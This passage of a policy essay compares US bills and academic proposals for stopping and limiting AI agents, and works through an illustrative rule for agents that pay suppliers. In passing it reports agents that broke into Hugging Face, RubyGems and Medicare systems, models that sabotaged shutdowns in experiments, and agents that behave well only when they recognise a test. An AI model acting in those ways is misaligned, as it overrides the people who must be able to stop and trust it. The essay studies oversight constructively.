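Supporters argue that a working stop would help the industry as well as the public. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers that their competitors cannot. Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*, a Czech report on the bill, reports a similar complaint from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the industry has an accelerator but no brakes. The commercial benefit is plausible, but neither man offers evidence of its size. If it were large, developers would already have a reason to promise more than they do.

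A critic quoted by Computer Weekly calls detection "the real bottleneck", since nobody can shut down an agent they never saw. The objection is strong because the bill requires a company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but not to look for incidents. A company that monitored less would find fewer incidents to report. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and asks for continuous automated monitoring. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control, which is compatible with Gates's position.

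The bill names the secretary as the person who decides, although the same critic complains that nobody has defined this. It sets no deadline for the decision and requires the company to act only "as soon as practicable". Other objections from the critic are stronger. An order could not stop copies of a model that anyone can download or copies that run abroad, and stopping a model would not undo a break-in. A shutdown mechanism at every large developer would also attract thieves and forgers, and the bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine.

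Senator John Kennedy wants the companies that own AI models to control the switch that stops them, without government involvement. Companies understand their systems better than the government does and can act sooner. But a company that stopped its model would lose revenue immediately, while other people might suffer most of the harm if it kept running. A company could decide first whether to stop its model and still have to obey an official who disagreed.

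A shutdown would also hurt businesses that depend on the model. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. The manufacturer is not critical infrastructure, so late payments to its suppliers might count for little. The duty to notify users starts once an order is issued, so the payments agent might already have stopped when the notice arrived. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart, so the manufacturer could not tell whether it needed a clerk for a week or a new system for a year.

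### Finding agents and punishing harm

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would include logs that nobody can secretly alter. The standards would be mandatory for federal agencies and their contractors but voluntary for most other organisations.

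Gottheimer compares the scheme to a driver's licence for agents. His co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, argues in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that "a pause is not a safeguard", because it does not reveal which agents are already on a hospital's network. He also fears that other countries would overtake the United States if it slowed down. His first argument is sound, but it applies to a general pause in AI development or construction. A country could halt one faulty agent without giving up its lead, and an organisation needs an inventory of its agents partly to know which ones to halt.

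An inventory would help the manufacturer distinguish its agent's payments from a clerk's, but it would help outsiders less. RubyGems could not have found OpenAI's agents in a list of its own software, and an agent that breaks into another company's system may not carry valid identification. The bill's supporters include Infoblox, which sells domain name management services and praises the use of the domain name system to identify agents. Infoblox knows the technology well but could also profit from that choice.

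The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would rely mainly on liability. It would extend federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. State and federal attorneys general could also sue to block offenders, so a court might order an agent stopped, but only after somebody had traced it.

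Hawley believes this would give companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe. It would strengthen the incentive for a large developer that expected to be caught, but it would do less about attacks like the one on RubyGems, which outside researchers took four months to trace. It would do nothing about wrong deductions, because they involve no hacking.

An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to the text reproduced on Congress.wiki. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A check before release could catch a dangerous model, but it would not cover what an agent did afterwards.

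### Proposals from November 2026

California published recommendations on 18 November that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, reports that the recommendations also call for verified containment plans and for independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. On 19 November, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither proposal was law on 23 November.

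Bureau of AI objects that both standards leave officials to decide under pressure what counts as enough evidence. It advises companies to write down their own triggers, rehearse a shutdown and record what else stops working. The manufacturer could rehearse a shutdown in an afternoon by switching the agent off and checking whether staff can still pay an urgent invoice. But a broad standard, unlike the Kill Switch Act's list, could cover a danger that nobody had anticipated. A law could combine fixed triggers for foreseeable failures with a general power for the rest.

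A third proposal, an update to the federal FRONTIER Act, would widen incident reporting and introduce civil penalties for near misses. Reports of near misses could reveal failures before they hurt anyone, and would help fill the gap left by incident databases. But penalties could discourage companies from recording near misses at all. If the manufacturer risked a fine each time its software recorded three refused payments, it might choose software that did not count them.

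## How a regulator could write layered rules for AI agents

None of these laws and bills limits whom an agent like the manufacturer's may pay or how much. Four academic proposals offer ways to limit such an agent, differing in who sets the limits and what those limits restrict.

### Keeping several ways to stop an agent

Under Perez's proposal, every company that controls a point where an agent could be halted would have to keep a working means of stopping it and use it when ordered. A shared plan would bind all of these companies before the agent started work, because no single company controls every point. The overseeing agency could also give emergency orders to companies that current AI laws leave out, such as cloud providers and services that host models.

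Perez adds fallbacks because any stop can fail. Machinery that an agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running without AI. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them.

The weakest premise is that somebody will know when to stop the agent. Perez acknowledges that nobody can order a halt to conduct that nobody has observed. As a partial remedy, deployers would report serious incidents to the authority and the system's provider at the same time. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This helps only with harm that the deployer notices, since a manufacturer can't report $15 discounts that it doesn't know its agent is taking.

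### Limiting the agent's degree of agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would have regulators limit a property of the AI system itself. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly the system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human help, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A probe, which is a simple formula trained on examples, would read each part from the numbers inside the model as it runs. Software would then adjust those numbers:

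new h = h + α × v

Here h is the set of numbers at one layer of the model, v is the direction that corresponds to a trait such as persistence, and α controls how far h is moved along v. The software would adjust α until the probe's reading reached a target. Regulators could set different targets for different industries and a ceiling for all developers. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

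Boddy and Joseph argue that an agent would find it harder to deceive a probe than a monitor that sees only its output. Lower persistence might also help the manufacturer, because an agent that gave up after one refused payment would be less likely to look for a way around the refusal.

But nobody has shown that probes can measure and control agency. The proposal builds on a 2024 experiment in which researchers read and changed a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that the method would also work for agency and acknowledge that this needs testing. Even if the method worked, an agent with very little agency could still pay a forged invoice. The manufacturer also couldn't adjust a model that runs on its developer's servers, so the developer would have to.

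### Limiting how long the agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person intervenes. The developer or deployer would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and supporting evidence to an authority for a decision. An agent could take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that every run of up to T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

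Osogami reasons that software can count an agent's actions even though nobody can observe everything the agent affects in an open environment. The proposal aims to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and it assumes that each permitted action is harmless by itself in normal circumstances. That assumption doesn't hold for payments, since a single transfer to a fraudster does harm.

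The step from T − 1 to T is the weakest part. An agent with ten kinds of action has 10 billion possible runs of ten actions, so any test covers a tiny share of them. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a particular date, or whenever it recognises a test. A record of safe short runs would then be poor evidence about longer ones. Osogami suggests the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. But some models have sabotaged shutdowns in experiments, so separate software should count the actions.

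### Forbidding certain acts in advance

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a list of prohibited acts, each traceable to a legitimate authority in the field concerned. Ahn compares this to the Garden of Eden, where people could use the other trees but not the tree of knowledge. A business agent, for example, could not:

- transfer money to an external account without explicit authorisation
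- send confidential data to an unauthorised address
- disable security monitoring or delete logs
- make a final high-impact legal or medical decision without review

Separate software would allow, hold or deny each of the agent's actions. It would have to hold or deny any irreversible, high-risk action if it couldn't tell whether the action was permitted.

This depends on someone foreseeing the harmful acts and describing them in terms that software can observe. Ahn accepts that software cannot mechanically apply a broad principle against grave harm, and wants any gap between the principle and the specific rules to be openly acknowledged as a gap in coverage. Ahn has not built or tested the system.

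Ahn's list is the easiest of the four proposals to apply to payments now, because banks and accountants already know many of the acts to forbid. The rule below combines that list with Perez's shared plan and Osogami's procedure for submitting limits, and leaves out limits on measured agency until somebody shows that the measurements work.

### An illustrative rule for agents that pay suppliers

This rule is an illustration, not an existing or proposed law. Its figures are for the manufacturer.

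1. Duty about results: the deployer must ensure that the agent pays only genuine debts, in the right amount and on time, and does not harm outsiders. Obeying the boundaries is no general defence. Proper verification of an account is a defence only to a claim that the account was false.
2. Standard boundaries: the regulator sets these for all deployers. The agent may pay only verified accounts and may write only to contacts on file, unless an employee approves. The agent cannot change the lists or limits. If the payment software cannot check a condition, it holds the payment.
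3. Proposed boundaries: the deployer proposes its other limits with evidence, and the regulator compares them with those of similar companies before approving them. The manufacturer's are $50,000 in unreconciled payments, $4,000 for a payment without an employee's approval, and $400 a minute.
4. Triggers: the deployer's software halts the agent after three requests in an hour to pay unverified accounts. It also halts the agent when unreconciled payments reach $39,000, which leaves room for delay, errors and payments in the bank's queue. A third trigger is a rise of five percentage points, since approval, in the share of spending that goes to accounts verified within the past year.
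5. Halt: the deployer's software blocks payments and messages and saves the logs, and a clerk holds queued transfers. The bank, the agent's builder and the model's developer carry out their parts of a plan that all have signed, and confirm when they have finished. The deployer keeps a clerk available to make urgent payments.
6. Notice: within 24 hours of a halt, the deployer tells the regulator and the agent's builder. It also tells suppliers whose payments will be late, and any outsider it finds the agent has harmed, whether or not that person has complained.
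7. Restart: the head of finance and a second person, who is not responsible for late payments, must agree that evidence from outside the agent explains the halt and that staff have corrected any fault. After a second justified halt in a year, the regulator must agree too.
8. Independent checks: an auditor assigned by the regulator checks 100 random payments and 100 random messages a month. The model's developer gives notice before changing the model, so that the deployer can repeat its tests with forged invoices.
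9. Revision: the regulator reviews the thresholds after six months and then every year, using the auditor's findings and the number of false halts. It may tighten a limit immediately but may loosen one only after a year of evidence. The original figures stay on record for comparison.

### A slow drift in whom the agent pays

Reed and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can shift as its interactions accumulate. Suppose the payments agent keeps notes on past disputes. Small repair firms complain whenever it questions an invoice, so it gradually questions fewer of their invoices. Newly verified firms then start charging for repairs they never made, and busy staff mark the jobs as done. Every account is verified and every invoice is below $4,000. False invoices make up 1% of the company's $500,000 monthly spending in the first month, 2% in the second, and so on.

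If the rest of the spending stays the same, the third trigger halts the agent at the end of the fifth month, after a loss of $75,000. The auditor would probably find the problem sooner. If false payments make up the same share of all payments by number as by value, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one false payment in the first month. By the end of the second month, the chance is 95% and the loss is $15,000. However, the auditor has to inspect the repairs, because a dishonest firm would confirm its invoice by telephone.

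Revising the starting figure every year could hide a slower drift. If the share rose by four points a year and the regulator reset the figure each time, the agent would never halt, and after three years 12% of spending could be going to false invoices. Keeping the original figure would prevent this, but it would also halt an honest company's agent if the company opened a factory and took on many new suppliers. The rule also has no trigger for drift among long-standing suppliers, so the auditor would be the only one who might catch it.

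### An outsider who never complains

Suppose a fraudster has used an engineering firm's name, and the agent again tries to accuse the firm of double billing. The firm has never dealt with the manufacturer, so its address is not on file and a clerk has to approve the message. The clerk can stop it, so the boundary can prevent the harm without a complaint.

The agent might instead warn an existing supplier that the engineering firm sends false invoices. The supplier is a permitted contact, so the message goes out. If the supplier then cancels an order with the firm, the firm may never learn why. No trigger halts the agent, and the duty about results has little effect because nobody sues.

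The auditor might still find the message, but if the agent sends 600 messages a month, a random sample of 100 has a one-in-six chance of including it. The auditor would then have to realise that the accusation was false. The regulator could improve the odds of finding the message by having the auditor read every message that names a company other than the recipient. There might be 30 of these a month, so reading them would take less time than reading the random sample. This check would not help an outsider whom the message described but did not name.

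### Many agents that each obey the rule

Suppose a steel distributor has 400 customers that each owe it $3,000 a month, and 300 of them use agents that run on the same model. The contracts allow 30 days for payment, but the agents normally pay after 10. After a false news report that the distributor is in trouble, all 300 agents wait until the last day to pay. The distributor receives $900,000 20 days later than usual, cannot pay its staff and goes out of business.

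Every agent stayed within its boundaries, and every customer paid a real debt on time. The whole rule fails here, including the duty about results. Each customer's records show one ordinary payment, so even a perfect audit of each company would find nothing wrong.

Reed and colleagues warn that agents with similar underlying models and overlapping training data may choose the same strategy without coordinating, and they expect the resulting herding to be stronger and faster than before. They cite the Mills Review, conducted for the UK's financial regulator in 2026, which recommended AI-assisted supervision that looks for patterns across firms. A UK parliamentary committee has called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. A similar test for payments could show many companies' agents the same false news report in a simulation and count how many delay payment.

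Osogami would extend the limit on consecutive actions to groups of agents. A central controller could count the group's actions, and agents that cooperate without one could report their actions to each other. But Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, as the actions of the 300 agents did.

Fisheries deal with combined effects by capping the number of turtles the whole fleet may catch, which works because catches from different boats can be added up. A regulator could likewise require payment software to report delays to a shared register, and investigate when too many delays affect the same supplier. Someone would have to know beforehand that delayed payments should be counted. A leak from the register could also start a panic about a financially healthy supplier.

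The illustrative rule could cause a combined effect, since agents that share a model may all halt on the same day. Clerks could make the most urgent payments, but many suppliers would still have to wait.

### Limits on meaning

Older industries set many of their boundaries in physical units, such as pounds per square inch for a reactor or kilometres for a rocket. A regulator can set some of the payments rule's limits in dollars and minutes, but has no unit for measuring how misleading an email is.

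Reed and colleagues suggest that AI should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. An experienced accounts clerk could help a court decide whether an email met that standard. But that judgement comes too late for a halt trigger, so limits on meaning fit better in the duty about results and the auditor's checks.

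### Private machines and foreign suppliers

Perez's plan depends on several companies being able to stop the agent. If the manufacturer downloaded an open model and ran it on its own computers, no outside developer or cloud company could switch it off. Perez found no law that covers the websites that distribute open models. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their permission, but these would not affect models running on older machines.

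The payments rule would still partly work because the money has to pass through a bank. A bank could refuse transfers to accounts outside the verified list, whichever model requested them. No similar institution could block a private agent from reaching the websites it might break into. Osogami acknowledges that malicious users could evade limits on autonomous operation, and would rely on penalties for developers and deployers who break the rules.

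An agent's suppliers may also be in several countries, which can make them hard to coordinate. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Reed and colleagues expect overlapping and contradictory rules if governments each regulate the same foreign AI supplier.

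Contracts can avoid some of this conflict. The UK's financial regulator requires firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. A payments regulator could require deployers to get similar promises from suppliers about stopping an agent. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist such terms because an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, and a small manufacturer would have little power to insist. Standard terms written by the regulator would strengthen the manufacturer's position.

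### The cost to small deployers

If each of the auditor's 200 monthly checks took ten minutes and an hour of the auditor's time cost $40, the audit would cost about $1,330 a month. For a manufacturer that makes 5,000 payments a month, that is about 27 cents a payment. A bakery that makes 50 payments a month would have all of them checked, which would take more than eight hours. If paying an invoice by hand took five minutes, the bakery could make all 50 payments itself in about four hours.

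Finding a given error rate takes about as many checks at a medium-sized company as at a large one, so reducing the sample in proportion to the company's size would not solve the problem. The regulator could instead pool small companies that use the same agent with the same settings and draw one sample from all of them. The agent's builder could pay for the checks and spread the cost among its customers. A pooled sample could easily miss one bakery whose staff verified accounts carelessly, so small companies without their own audits should also have lower payment limits, as Hawaiian boats without an observer have lower swordfish limits.

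### Starting with a few uses

These problems are a reason to start with a few high-stakes uses, such as payments and access to medical records. Mistakes there can be expensive or permanent, so checks are more likely to be justified. The regulator can also build on existing records and institutions. It would learn how often agents halt when they are working properly, and how many faults the auditors find, before it wrote rules for other uses.

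Reed and colleagues give a reason to avoid applying the same detailed rules to all agents. A requirement that suits credit scoring might be wrong for moderating online content, and a fixed list of risky uses leaves out dangers that nobody expected. They think regulators may have to rely on companies to devise their own precautions, because regulators may not know enough about how each company uses its agents. A general rule could also impose the bakery's costs on companies whose agents do little more than sort files.

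However, narrow rules would have missed the worst incidents of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal were in testing or training, so a rule for companies that use payment agents would not have applied to them. A few general requirements therefore seem justified from the start for any agent that can act on the open internet, whatever its purpose. Its operator should be able to stop it, should keep records that the agent cannot alter, and should give outsiders a way to find out whom to contact, which would have helped RubyGems.
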